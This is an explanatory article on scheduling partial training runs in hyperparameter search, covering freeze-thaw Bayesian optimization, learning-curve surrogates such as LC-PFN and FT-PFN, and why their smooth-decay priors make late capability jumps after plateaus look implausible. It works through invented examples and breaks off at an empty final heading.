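# Scheduling partial training runs by extrapolating learning curves when capabilities can jump

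## What is a partial-run scheduler, and what does it assume?

A partial-run scheduler is a rule for dividing a limited amount of computing among many possible designs of a machine-learning model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over many small steps. Before training starts, the developer has to choose the architecture, the training data, the size of the steps (the learning rate) and many other settings, known as hyperparameters. Each complete set of choices is a candidate, and there are nearly always more candidates than the budget can fully train. A scheduler gives each candidate a little training, compares the results and chooses which one to train further. The others stay saved on disk so that the developer can resume training them later.

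Partial-run scheduling comes from what practitioners already did by hand. Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, noted that human experts often seem able to tell from a half-finished run whether a model will ever be useful. They proposed an algorithm that pauses one run, starts or resumes another, and returns to the first if the evidence changes. A partial run is one that stops before its planned end, with its state saved. Early discarding means ending a candidate for good based on its partial run. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish this from early stopping, which ends a run because its own curve has flattened, regardless of how other candidates perform.

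Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, define the problem in terms of f(c, b), the score of candidate c after b increments, where an increment is the smallest portion of training the scheduler can assign. The scheduler must divide a budget of at most B increments among the candidates so that the highest score observed for any candidate at any point is as high as possible. Only the best score counts, so training a losing candidate only shows that it loses. In *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, by Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), an increment is one epoch (a full pass through the training data) or one interval between saved checkpoints. They also replace the fixed budget with a penalty for each increment, and the search ends when more training no longer seems worth the penalty.

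Some schedulers use only the scores observed so far. Others contain a surrogate, a statistical model that forecasts the rest of each candidate's curve from the parts already observed, with a margin of uncertainty.

### What the curve measures

A learning curve plots the measured performance of one candidate against the training it has received. Its asymptote is the level it would approach with unlimited training. Performance can be measured in different ways, and the choice matters a lot here. Training loss, which training drives down, is the average penalty for the model's errors on the data it learns from. Validation loss is the same penalty on held-out data. Task accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into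 weight updates, for training language models. They ranked the optimizers by validation loss, as a proxy for usefulness on real tasks, and separately tracked accuracy on a set of benchmarks.

Loss can fall for a while without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model has to pick one of five answers, and training raises the probability of the right one from 1% to 20%. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, falls from 4.6 to 1.6. If some wrong answer still has a probability of 30%, the model still picks a wrong answer, and accuracy stays the same.

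Learning curves are also noisy. The seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data, and two runs of the same candidate with different seeds give different curves. Mohr and van Rijn define the true learning curve as an average over seeds and over all the training sets one might have drawn, which nobody can compute. A scheduler usually has only one curve per candidate, because repeating every run would use up the compute that the scheduler is meant to save.

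### Three things that can run along the bottom

A partial-run scheduler works with a curve of performance against training time within one run. Each increment of training adds a point to the right-hand end of this curve, which Mohr and van Rijn call an iteration curve. Their observation curve plots performance against the amount of training data and looks much the same, but each point is a separate model trained to completion on a dataset of that size. Curves of performance against model size or total compute also have a separate finished model at each point.

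An iteration curve tracks performance as a learner trains longer on a fixed dataset, while an observation curve tracks performance as the dataset grows. The distinction is somewhat less clear for large language models, because their pretraining often repeats little data, so more steps also mean more data. Even so, the state of a long run after a billion tokens differs from that of a finished run of a billion tokens.

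The optimizer comparison by Wen and colleagues has findings along all three axes, none of which could have been deduced from the other two. Within a run, the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls. Across model sizes, the speedup of the fastest optimizers over AdamW, the standard choice, shrinks from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Across amounts of data, Muon wins when data are modest for the size of the model but loses to Kron and Soap at eight times the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

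Findings about learning curves plotted against dataset size may not apply to curves plotted against training time. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves for 28 learning algorithms on 265 datasets and found that about 14% significantly broke the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. This figure shouldn't be read as the share of training runs that break the pattern, because the curves plot performance against dataset size, the data are tables rather than text or images, and the rate depends heavily on the algorithm (1.5% for decision trees, 58% for one kind of support vector machine). In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image classifier DenseNet121 beats MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples but loses to it with 240. That reversal depends on changing the dataset size, so it would never arise for a scheduler that pauses and resumes runs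 on a fixed dataset.

The same mistake can also give false reassurance. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) left a well-regarded discarding method out of their comparison because it relies on diminishing returns, which they regard as typical of learning curves over dataset size but not over epochs.

### What has to be true for this to work

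A partial-run scheduler assumes that the developer can stop a run and resume it with little overhead. Rakotoarison and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because saving checkpoints is common practice in deep learning. That seems right for the small networks in most scheduler benchmarks, but restarting a large pretraining run adds noticeable overhead. *K2-V2* (2025) reports rolling training back automatically only after wide spikes in the loss, which indicate that a run is diverging, and letting narrow spikes pass to avoid the restart overhead. This case probably overstates the overhead of pausing, because a rollback, unlike a pause, also discards finished work.

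Early performance must also carry information about final performance. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Egele and colleagues, who trained 200 random configurations of a fully connected network for one epoch each, then trained only the best three to the full 100 epochs. Over 17 datasets, this usually performed almost as well as training all 200 to the end, though on some datasets the difference was statistically significant. Their explanation is that on every dataset, some of the eventual best networks were already among the best at the start. This condition is weaker than requiring the early ranking to match the final one, but it is enough for a scheduler, which needs only one good candidate to survive.

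How early a scheduler can reliably pick the winning setting seems to vary without much warning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers direct preference optimization, a way of fine-tuning a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. For Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the eventual winner was already leading about 20% of the way through a run. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the eventual winner first took the lead at step 1,400, roughly 70% of the way through, and the selection was unstable again at the last checkpoint before the end.

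Any rule that keeps only the current leaders assumes that the discarded curves would not have crossed the surviving ones. When this is wrong, the rule discards slow starters that would have finished ahead, a problem Egele and colleagues discuss as "short-horizon bias". Even smooth curves can cross. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, varied the length of warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. With a high peak rate, a run with a longer warmup can start out worse than one with a shorter warmup and end up better, and the two curves cross after both warmups are over. In their best runs of 128,000 updates, warmup took up 23% to 39% of training.

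They explain the crossing with a simple model in which the loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. In a direction of curvature h, one step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining loss by (1 − ηh)². In shallow directions ηh is small, so larger steps make faster progress and a long warmup slows it. In the steepest directions ηh may be just under 2, where the factor is again close to 1. If ηh is 1.99, for example, each step leaves 98% of the loss in place. Warmup passes through lower rates, which remove error in these steep directions that the peak rate would barely reduce. A longer warmup therefore gives a higher loss at first but a lower loss later.

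Finally, the scheduler has to compare candidates at comparable points, and the main obstacle is the learning rate. Many runs lower it along a cosine curve, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the rate at every step then depends on the planned length of the run. Halfway through, the rate is still midway between its highest and lowest values, whereas a run planned for half the length would have reached the lowest by then. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper about a new optimizer, uses runs of 3.2 billion tokens, so its results at 0.4 billion tokens are not what runs planned to end there would have given. Two candidates on the same schedule can still be compared with each other at that point.

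However, a fair comparison partway through training may not predict the final ranking. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers can switch rank while the learning rate falls, so a comparison made before that phase can pick the wrong optimizer even if both candidates follow the same plan. Topollai and Choromanska avoided this problem by holding the rate constant after warmup, so that any point on a run could serve as an endpoint. They also checked that adding a final decay mostly preserved the ranking of the warmup lengths.

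Increments can also differ in running time, since an epoch takes longer for a large network than for a small one. In *ICICLE*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) account for this on one benchmark by counting each epoch's recorded running time against the budget.

### Four candidates and sixteen increments

An invented example shows where the second assumption holds and where it fails. Four candidates each need 10 increments, and the developer has a budget of 16 in total. Scores are percentages of correct answers on a task with ten equally likely choices, so guessing would score 10 on average.

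| Increment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 58 | 62 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 75 | 76 |
| C | 25 | 33 | 38 | 41 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 80 | 84 |

The simplest rule gives every candidate two increments, then gives all the remaining increments to the leader. The first round uses 8 increments and produces scores of 52, 40, 33 and 10. A leads, and the remaining 8 increments are exactly enough to finish its run, at a score of 66. The same 8 increments would have taken B to 76 or D to 84. The budget was therefore enough to train the best candidate, D, but the rule used it on the third best, A.

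A forecast can prevent the error of missing B. A and B are both concave curves, so the gain per increment never grows (papers that plot error instead of accuracy call the same shape convex). But A's gains shrink faster. Suppose that after the first round the developer gives A and B one more increment each. A's last two gains are then 12 and 6, and B's are 10 and 8. If each curve's gains keep shrinking by the same ratio, A levels off at 58 + 6 = 64 and B at 48 + 32 = 80. The developer gives the remaining 6 increments to B, which reaches 75. Fredsgaard and colleagues argue for forecasting because rules based on performance so far can stop runs that would improve late and continue runs that later level off, while a forecast makes it possible to return to a run that started weakly.

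The same arithmetic predicts no improvement for D, because its gain so far is zero and shrinking a zero gain still leaves zero. More elaborate surrogates rest on similar assumptions. Swersky and colleagues assume that training loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value, and Rakotoarison and colleagues expect curves that are noisy but improve, converge and show diminishing returns. Under either assumption, a flat start suggests that the curve is already close to its final value.

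A plateau is a stretch of training in which measured performance hardly changes. D has one over its first seven increments and A has one over its last four. Mohr and van Rijn use the plain word for the final flat stretch and call the other sort intermediate, but nobody can tell which sort a run is on until it either moves or ends. A fifth candidate with a bug in its data, stuck at 10 for good, would match D number for number through the seventh increment. (D's loss might have been falling all along, of course. The table has only accuracy.)

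A capability jump is a large rise in measured performance over a short stretch of training or scale, following a plateau. D jumps when it goes from 10 to 80 in two increments. Its third to seventh increments brought no immediate gain, but D could not have reached the jump without them. Vu and colleagues value an increment as its expected immediate gain, minus a penalty for the resources it uses, plus an option value, which comes from the later decisions that the new observation makes possible. All the value of D's early increments is option value. But a scheduler computes option value from its surrogate's forecasts, so if the surrogate assigns no probability to a jump, the scheduler's estimate of the value of continuing D is negative.

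## How does freeze-thaw optimisation choose which run to continue?

Freeze-thaw optimization, which Swersky and colleagues proposed in 2014, gives the next epoch of training to the candidate whose next result should be most informative about which candidate has the lowest asymptote, meaning the lowest loss if every candidate could train to the end. The other runs stay frozen. Rakotoarison and colleagues instead seek the best observed score, which doesn't have to be forecast. The asymptote does, because a partial run hasn't reached it yet. The algorithm therefore needs a surrogate for learning curves and a rule for acting on its forecasts, and both build on older tools.

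### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimization

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. It is defined by a mean function and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at any two points. Frazier (2018) explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that kernels usually give nearby points a high correlation, because similar inputs should have similar outputs. In hyperparameter search, a point is one candidate's settings and the value is its final score. Suppose every candidate's final score has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 before any training, and two similar candidates have a correlation of 0.8. If the first finishes at 70, the forecast for the second rises to 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 68, and its standard deviation shrinks to 6. The forecast for a candidate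 uncorrelated with the first stays at 60, with a standard deviation of 10.

Bayesian optimization uses such a model to choose experiments when only a few can be run. After each result, it updates the model, rates every possible next experiment with a quickly computed formula called an acquisition function, and runs the one with the highest rating. The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which the next observation is forecast to beat the best score so far, counting shortfalls as zero. For a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a best score y*, it equals (μ − y*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − y*)/σ and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. With a best score of 70, the similar candidate in the example has an expected improvement of 1.5 points and the unrelated one 0.8, so the similar one goes first.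 Expected improvement increases with the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the unrelated candidate would go first if its standard deviation were 15 instead of 10, which would raise its expected improvement to 2.3.

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, each experiment is a complete training run. To use partial runs, Swersky and colleagues needed a kernel over training time as well as one over hyperparameters.

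### A kernel built from decaying exponentials

The kernel over time expresses their assumption of roughly exponential decay. A single exponential, e^(−λt), falls from 1 at step 0 towards 0 at a rate set by λ. Nobody knows the right rate in advance, and a real curve may have fast and slow components. They therefore model a curve's distance from its asymptote as a mixture of exponentials with every rate from zero upwards, each with a random coefficient that averages zero. A component with rate λ contributes e^(−λt) × e^(−λt′) to the covariance between steps t and t′. Adding up the contributions, with a weight ψ(λ) on each rate, gives the kernel:

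k(t, t′) = ∫ e^(−λt) e^(−λt′) ψ(λ) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

For the weights they use a gamma density, ψ(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α), where α and β are positive parameters and Γ is the gamma function. This choice makes the integral easy. The three exponentials merge into e^(−λ(t + t′ + β)), and the integral of λ^(α−1) e^(−λs) is Γ(α)/s^α. Setting s = t + t′ + β, the two factors of Γ(α) cancel and leave

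k(t, t′) = β^α / (t + t′ + β)^α.

The parameter β sets the timescale in steps, and α sets how quickly the covariance falls off beyond it. The algorithm uses the curves observed so far to infer both parameters and a noise term for the jitter between epochs.

The mixture allows for slower learning than the phrase "exponential decay" suggests. With α = β = 1, the standard deviation of a curve from its asymptote is 1 at step 0 and 0.22 at step 10. A single exponential with a rate of 1 would have shrunk to 0.00005 by then.

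The formula also lets loss rise as easily as fall, since the random coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive. *syne_tune.optimizer.schedulers.searchers.bayesopt.gpautograd.kernel.freeze_thaw module*, a documentation page for the open-source tuning library Syne Tune, points out that the argument in the 2014 paper supports a nonzero mean. The library's kernel makes that correction, though the page describes the kernel as mostly for debugging.

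### Two levels of model

The simplest way to combine hyperparameters and time would be to fit one Gaussian process to every observation from every run. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process take time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, which is N³T³ for N candidates with T observations each.

Swersky and colleagues instead split the model into two levels. At the upper level, one Gaussian process over hyperparameters covers all the asymptotes, so that similar candidates have similar asymptotes. At the lower level, each curve has its own Gaussian process over time, which uses the kernel above and describes how the curve approaches its asymptote. The curves are independent of each other given the asymptotes, which reduces the computation to N³ + T³ + NT². For 50 candidates with 100 observations each, this is about 1.6 million operations instead of 125 billion, ignoring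 constant factors.

The four invented candidates from the earlier table illustrate what the lower level does with a partial run. With α = β = 1, no noise and no information from other candidates, the best estimate of the asymptote after two observations, y₁ and y₂, is 2.5y₂ − 1.5y₁. After three observations, it is 7y₃ − 8y₂ + 2y₁.

| Candidate | Scores so far | Estimate after 2 | Estimate after 3 | Score at increment 10 |
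|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 52, 58 | 70 | 70 | 66 |
| B | 30, 40, 48 | 55 | 76 | 76 |
| C | 25, 33, 38 | 45 | 52 | 45 |
| D | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 84 |

One extra increment is enough to move B ahead of A. The exact match for B is luck, and weights as large as 7 and −8 would greatly magnify any noise in the scores. With a realistic noise term, the weights are smaller and the forecasts more conservative. The estimate for D stays at 10 because the weights add up to 1 for every α and β, so the estimated asymptote of a flat curve is its current level.

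The upper level then shares these estimates between candidates, so a good partial run raises the forecast asymptote of its neighbours in hyperparameter space, including untrained ones. But the independence assumption limits how much one curve can improve the forecast of another. Vu and colleagues show that in surrogates of this kind, other candidates affect the forecast of a run's next score only through its asymptote, and only weakly. In their own version, after one observation of a run, raising its estimated asymptote by 1 point raises the forecast of its next score by 0.12 points.

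The two-level model doesn't carry the timing of a jump over from one candidate to another, which matters a lot if capabilities can jump. Suppose one candidate jumps after a long plateau while a nearly identical candidate is still on its plateau. A developer would suspect that the second will soon jump too. In the model, the first candidate's success raises the second's forecast asymptote somewhat. The curves also share α and β, so the surrogate can learn a typical speed of decay from all of them together, but it has no parameter for when a jump happens.

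### One decision

Each round starts with a basket of 10 partly trained candidates and 3 new ones. The algorithm fills each group with the candidates that have the highest expected improvement at the asymptote, and it rebuilds the basket after every new observation.

Swersky and colleagues reject the simpler rule of training whichever candidate in the basket has the highest expected improvement, because the search would keep starting new candidates and never return to earlier ones. Each observation of a run narrows the forecast of its asymptote, and expected improvement falls as the forecast narrows. For example, if a started candidate's forecast equals the best score so far with a standard deviation of 3 points, its expected improvement is 1.2 points. A new candidate with a forecast 5 points lower but a standard deviation of 12 has an expected improvement of 2.7 points.

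"Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization" says that new candidates have the highest expected improvement "by definition". A started run with an excellent forecast can easily beat a typical untried candidate, but the new candidates in the basket are the best ones from the whole space of settings. If the settings can vary continuously, that space includes untrained near-copies of the excellent run, with practically the same forecast. With a fixed list of candidates, the argument is weaker, and a started run may well have the highest expected improvement. The argument also applies only to expected improvement at the asymptote. Vu and colleagues apply expected improvement to the next observed score instead, and their scheduler continues runs it has started.

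Freeze-thaw makes the final choice by entropy search, which Hennig and Schuler (2011) developed in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* for finding the minimum of an expensive function. They keep a probability distribution over where the minimum lies, and argue that the next evaluation should go where it would most reduce uncertainty about this location, which may not be where the minimum probably is. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p log p over all possible locations, which is zero when one location is certain and largest when all are equally likely. One more epoch of a half-finished run seldom gives a new best result, and is useful mainly for predicting the rest of the curve. Expected improvement, by contrast, assumes that the main benefit of an observation is a better result at the point observed, as Frazier notes.

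In freeze-thaw, the locations are the 13 candidates in the basket, and the choice takes four steps:

1. Draw many joint samples of the 13 asymptotes from the surrogate, and count how often each candidate has the best one. These shares are the current probabilities of being best.
2. For each candidate, draw about five imagined values for its next observation from the surrogate's forecast. For a started run this is the next point on its curve, and for a new candidate it is the first.
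3. Add each imagined value to the data in turn, recompute the probabilities, and record how far their entropy has fallen.
4. Average the falls for each candidate, and train the candidate with the largest average.

That comes to about 65 imagined observations for one real one. (In the published formula the entropy difference is the other way round. With the usual definition of entropy, an implementation that copied it literally would pick the least informative candidate.)

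Suppose the basket has three candidates. E has had a long run and is close to its asymptote, F has had two epochs, and G is new. E and F each have a 45% chance of being best and G has 10%, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. F's next result is equally likely to be good or bad. A good result would change the chances of E, F and G to 15%, 80% and 5%, and a bad one would change them to 75%, 10% and 15%. The entropy would be 0.88 bits after a good result and 1.05 after a bad one, so observing F reduces it by 0.40 bits on average. E's next result would change E's chance of being best only to 50% or 40%, reducing the entropy by about 0.01 bits on average. The method therefore gives the next epoch to F, even though E is just as likely to be best.

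The kernel makes freeze-thaw optimisation favour short runs. With α = β = 1 and no noise, the asymptote's standard deviation after T observations is 1/√(T(T + 2)), so the third observation reduces the variance by about 33 times as much as the tenth. An untried candidate's asymptote is even more uncertain, but if that candidate is unlikely to be best, resolving the uncertainty may hardly change each candidate's probability of being best.

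After the chosen candidate has trained for its epoch, the cycle starts again. Rakotoarison and colleagues describe freeze-thaw methods in general as this loop with a replaceable surrogate and selection rule, and later work has replaced both. The 2014 algorithm has no rule for ending the search, so the developer has to set a budget.

### Three small tests

Swersky and colleagues tested the algorithm five times on each of three problems. The first was logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. It had five hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the number of examples per update. The second was online latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds topics in text, on 250,000 Wikipedia documents. It also had five hyperparameters, and the model was scored on how well it predicted a held-out tenth of the documents. The third was probabilistic matrix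 factorization, which predicts how users will rate films, on 100,000 MovieLens ratings. It had three hyperparameters.

The baseline was a Bayesian optimizer, state of the art at the time, that treated the number of epochs, from 1 to 100, as a hyperparameter. It could learn to make short runs, but it couldn't pause a run and return to it later. Freeze-thaw reached a lower average loss for the same total number of epochs on all three problems. The gap was widest for LDA, where the authors suspect that a few epochs are enough to predict the shape of the curve.

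On the matrix factorization problem, they also plotted which runs the algorithm extended and when. It began with a few epochs for each of many settings, then continued one promising run for much longer. Later it often returned to earlier runs and extended them a few epochs at a time. The entropy rule should produce this behaviour.

These results are encouraging but fairly narrow. The authors call the improvement significant but report no statistical test, and they did only five runs per problem. They credit the ability to stop and restart runs, but freeze-thaw also used a surrogate for curves and a different acquisition function, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the three. A simple rule that pauses and resumes runs without any forecast might have done well too. The authors also measured computation in epochs, although an epoch takes longer with 100 topics than with 2, and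 they assumed that the surrogate took negligible time.

The models are also small ones from 2014, and none is a deep neural network. Logistic regression is among the trained models least likely to show a capability jump, since its loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. The tests show that the assumption of smooth decay was good enough for these three problems, but they provide no evidence about curves with long plateaus.

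### What the kernel rules out

The kernel determines how improbable a late rise is under the prior. With α = β = 1, the prior standard deviation of a curve from its asymptote at step t is 1/√(2t + 1), which is 0.58 at step 1, 0.22 at step 10 and 0.07 at step 100. If one unit is 40 percentage points of accuracy, the standard deviation at step 100 is about 3 points, so a later rise of 70 points would be about 25 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a deviation of even 5 standard deviations is below one in a million.

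Candidate D jumped much earlier, from 10 to 80 between its seventh and ninth increments. On the same scale, the prior standard deviation of the change between those increments is 1.6 points, so the jump is 43 standard deviations out. Other values of α and β allow slower decay, but they can't make the jump plausible. No decaying exponential, or mixture of decaying exponentials, falls by more than 9.2% of its starting height between steps 7 and 9. Even the most favourable parameters therefore give a standard deviation of only 3.7 points, which puts the jump 19 standard deviations out.

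Uncertainty about the asymptote doesn't help either. The asymptote is a constant, so it adds the same amount to every point on the curve and doesn't affect the difference between two points. By D's seventh increment, the surrogate (again without noise) estimates D's asymptote at 10, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If similar candidates had done well enough to suggest an asymptote of 50, with a standard deviation of 20, the combined estimate would be only 12. Noise in the observations would widen these margins somewhat.

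D would then have practically no chance of being best according to the surrogate, and none of the imagined next observations would change that, so its expected information gain would be close to zero. In a search with more than ten started candidates, D would probably drop out of the basket. Freeze-thaw never discards a run for good, so the algorithm could still return to D, but only if D's neighbours produced strong results, and their influence weakens with every flat observation.

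Swersky and colleagues called exponential decay a key assumption of the algorithm. They suggested that where it does not hold, it would be interesting to try more flexible priors, such as a Gaussian process over hyperparameters and time with a separable covariance. This covariance multiplies a kernel that compares the hyperparameters of two observations by one that compares their times. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Gaussian Processes for Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Structure*, later built such a model for partial runs, using generic kernels that do not assume curves decay. Its computing time grows roughly as N³ + T³, so it does not need to treat the curves as independent to keep computation manageable. A joint model also lets the shape of one curve affect the forecast of another, but it has no earlier jump to learn from when it forecasts the first candidate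 to jump.

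## How accurately can the rest of a learning curve be forecast?

FT-PFN, a surrogate from 2024, forecasts the later scores of small networks with a typical error of 6 or 7 percentage points. On a benchmark that includes Transformers and large image classifiers, the error is about 17 points. Both figures are averages over existing benchmark curves, which can hide a complete failure on a rare curve shape. A surrogate can forecast only the shapes that its assumptions allow.

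### From one kernel to many formulas

*Speeding Up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks by Extrapolation of Learning Curves* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) models a curve as a weighted sum of 11 growth formulas plus noise, whereas the 2014 freeze-thaw method used a kernel. Several of the formulas can start slowly and steepen before they flatten, so the family includes S-shaped curves as well as concave ones. The method forecasts each curve separately, without using the candidate's hyperparameters.

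To estimate uncertainty, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of parameter settings and favours those that fit the observed part of the curve. The spread of the resulting continuations is the forecast. Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues timed this kind of sampling in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), and the most accurate version took 103 seconds per forecast. That is slow for a scheduler that may need hundreds of new forecasts after every epoch.

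*Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Kadra, Janowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a single formula for every curve. Its surrogate, Deep Power Laws (DPL), forecasts the loss after b epochs as p + q·b^(−r). A small neural network takes a candidate's hyperparameters and outputs p, q and r, so evidence from one candidate's curve can improve the forecast for another. DPL trains five such networks from different random starts and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. When q and r are positive, the predicted loss falls fastest at the start and ever more slowly afterwards, so the formula can't represent even a gentle S-shape or a plateau before a jump.

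Even for a concave curve, the forecast depends on the formula. The earlier forecast from candidate A's first three scores was 64 at increment 10, and the actual score was 66. That forecast assumed that gains shrink by a constant ratio, which makes the curve an exponential. A power law through the same three points forecasts 72 and levels off at 107%, which is impossible.

*Supervising the Multi-Fidelity Race of Hyperparameter Configurations* (Wistuba, Kadra and Grabocka, 2022) forecasts learning curves with a surrogate called DyHPO instead of a formula for the curve. DyHPO is a Gaussian process with a deep kernel, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them. The search retrains this network as results come in. DyHPO can in principle fit any shape, including a jump that has already happened. But it forecasts only one epoch ahead, so during a plateau its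 forecast can't include a jump that is several epochs away.

### Training a network on invented curves

A prior-fitted network replaces the sampling with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Adriaensen and colleagues built the first one for learning curves, LC-PFN. They generated 10 million synthetic curves from three of the older formulas with random parameters and weights. They cut each curve at a random point and trained the network to forecast a later score from the part before the cut. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 score ranges, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true score. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

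This procedure makes the network approximate the correct Bayesian forecast. Many synthetic curves start in roughly the same way and then diverge. If 80% of them level off near 60 and 20% climb to 75, the network minimises its average penalty by giving those outcomes probabilities of 80% and 20%. Müller and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. If no synthetic curve jumps after a plateau, the ideal forecast therefore gives such a jump a probability of zero.

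A developer enters the scores observed so far and the epoch of interest, and the network returns a forecast in less than a tenth of a second without changing its weights. On synthetic curves, one version of LC-PFN slightly outperformed the best MCMC sampler and was 15,000 times faster.

Adriaensen and colleagues also tested LC-PFN as a way to decide which runs to stop early. Each search took candidates in a fixed order and couldn't return to a run after dropping it. After every epoch, the network estimated, for each later epoch, the probability that the run would beat the best score so far. The search dropped the run if none of these probabilities exceeded 5%. The test covered 53 tasks, with 40 random candidate orders per task and a budget equal to 20 full runs for each search.

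On 45 of the tasks, the rule was 2 to 6 times faster than training every run to the end, and on five others it was up to twice as fast. Training every run to the end is a weak baseline, but LC-PFN also did better on average than stopping a run after a set number of epochs without improvement.

The rule failed on the remaining three tasks, which all came from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image classifiers. Those curves have an inflection point, where the gains stop growing and start to shrink. Adriaensen and colleagues think this probably caused the failures, since their synthetic curves contain nothing similar. The older set of 11 formulas gave better forecasts on this benchmark when only a small part of the curve was visible. Discarding a run only at 99.9% confidence, instead of 95%, removed most of the harm, but higher confidence levels also reduced most of the speed-ups on other tasks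 to a factor of 2 or less. The method failed on these curves even though an inflection point is a much milder departure from diminishing returns than a capability jump.

### Which curves FT-PFN learned from

FT-PFN, the surrogate in the ifBO scheduler (Rakotoarison et al., 2024), forecasts many curves together. Each of its 2 million training examples is a set of 1,000 scores from synthetic runs on one imaginary task. A neural network with random weights turns each run's hyperparameters into the parameters of its curve, so runs with similar hyperparameters get similar curves. In training, FT-PFN receives some of the scores in each set and learns to forecast the others.

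A synthetic curve starts at a score y₀ and heads for an asymptote y∞. With time t running from 0 to 1 over the longest permitted run, the score is

y(t) = y₀ + (y∞ − y₀) × [w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + w₃f₃(t) + w₄f₄(t)] + noise,

where the weights w add up to 1. Each f is a growth function that rises from 0 towards 1. In the table, s is the time at which the function saturates, ε is the share of its rise still missing at that time, and a controls its curvature.

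| Function | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| pow4 | 1 − (1 + (ε^(−1/a) − 1)·t/s)^(−a) | concave |
| exp4 | 1 − ε^((t/s)^a) | concave if a ≤ 1, otherwise S-shaped |
| ilog4 | 1 − ln a / ln(a + (a^(1/ε) − a)·t/s) | concave |
| hill4 | 1 − 1/(1 + (1/ε − 1)·(t/s)^a) | concave if a ≤ 1, otherwise S-shaped |

Each function also has a break at time s, after which it moves along its curve at a new rate. The rate is 1 minus a random positive number, so a break can only slow or reverse the function. In 37% of draws the rate is negative and performance falls, which represents a run that diverges. Half of the breaks come after the run ends and have no effect. Rakotoarison and colleagues found that including divergence improved both the forecasts and the resulting searches.

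None of the four functions has a plateau and a jump as a built-in feature, but exp4 can come close. With a = 10 and ε = 0.01, it has completed about 5% of its rise when t is 64% of s, and about 89% when t is 93% of s. Such large exponents are rare, because the prior draws ln a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That puts a above 10 in about 1% of draws. (A typical exponent for hill4 is 1.65, which gives only a gentle S.)

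A flat start also requires the other functions to have little weight, since pow4 and ilog4 begin to rise immediately. Under the prior, all combinations of weights are equally likely, so exp4 has at least 90% of the weight in one draw out of 1,000. If the weight and the exponent are independent, about one synthetic curve in 100,000 meets both conditions. This is a rough figure, because other combinations can produce a similar shape.

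Under the prior, curves that start flat and stay flat are far more common than curves that start flat and then jump. The prior draws the asymptote uniformly between the starting score and an upper limit, usually 1, so a candidate that starts at 10% has about a 1% chance of an asymptote within one percentage point of its start. For a candidate like D, the prior odds of a permanent plateau over a jump are about 1,000 to 1, and an accurately trained network should reproduce those odds.

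Odds like these may be reasonable for most flat candidates. On some tasks in Taskset, a benchmark of training runs, Adriaensen and colleagues found that up to 90% of runs never improved much on their initial performance. But a scheduler only has to find one excellent candidate, and with these odds it would abandon D along with the failures.

The prior gives a higher probability to a jump that follows an early gain, because such a curve requires exp4 to have only part of the weight. In about one curve in 270, exp4 has at least 30% of the weight and an exponent above 10. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) similarly describes intermediate plateaus as one concave curve followed by another. He adds that averaging over several learners or skills can also create a plateau that none of them has individually.

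FT-PFN might also make better use of a neighbour's jump than the 2014 model does. Similar synthetic candidates share their saturation times and exponents as well as their asymptotes. If one candidate jumps late, the network could in principle forecast a late jump for a similar candidate that is still on its plateau. But it would have to learn this from very few examples, and none of the experiments with ifBO tests this case separately.

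### A random horizon and a random threshold

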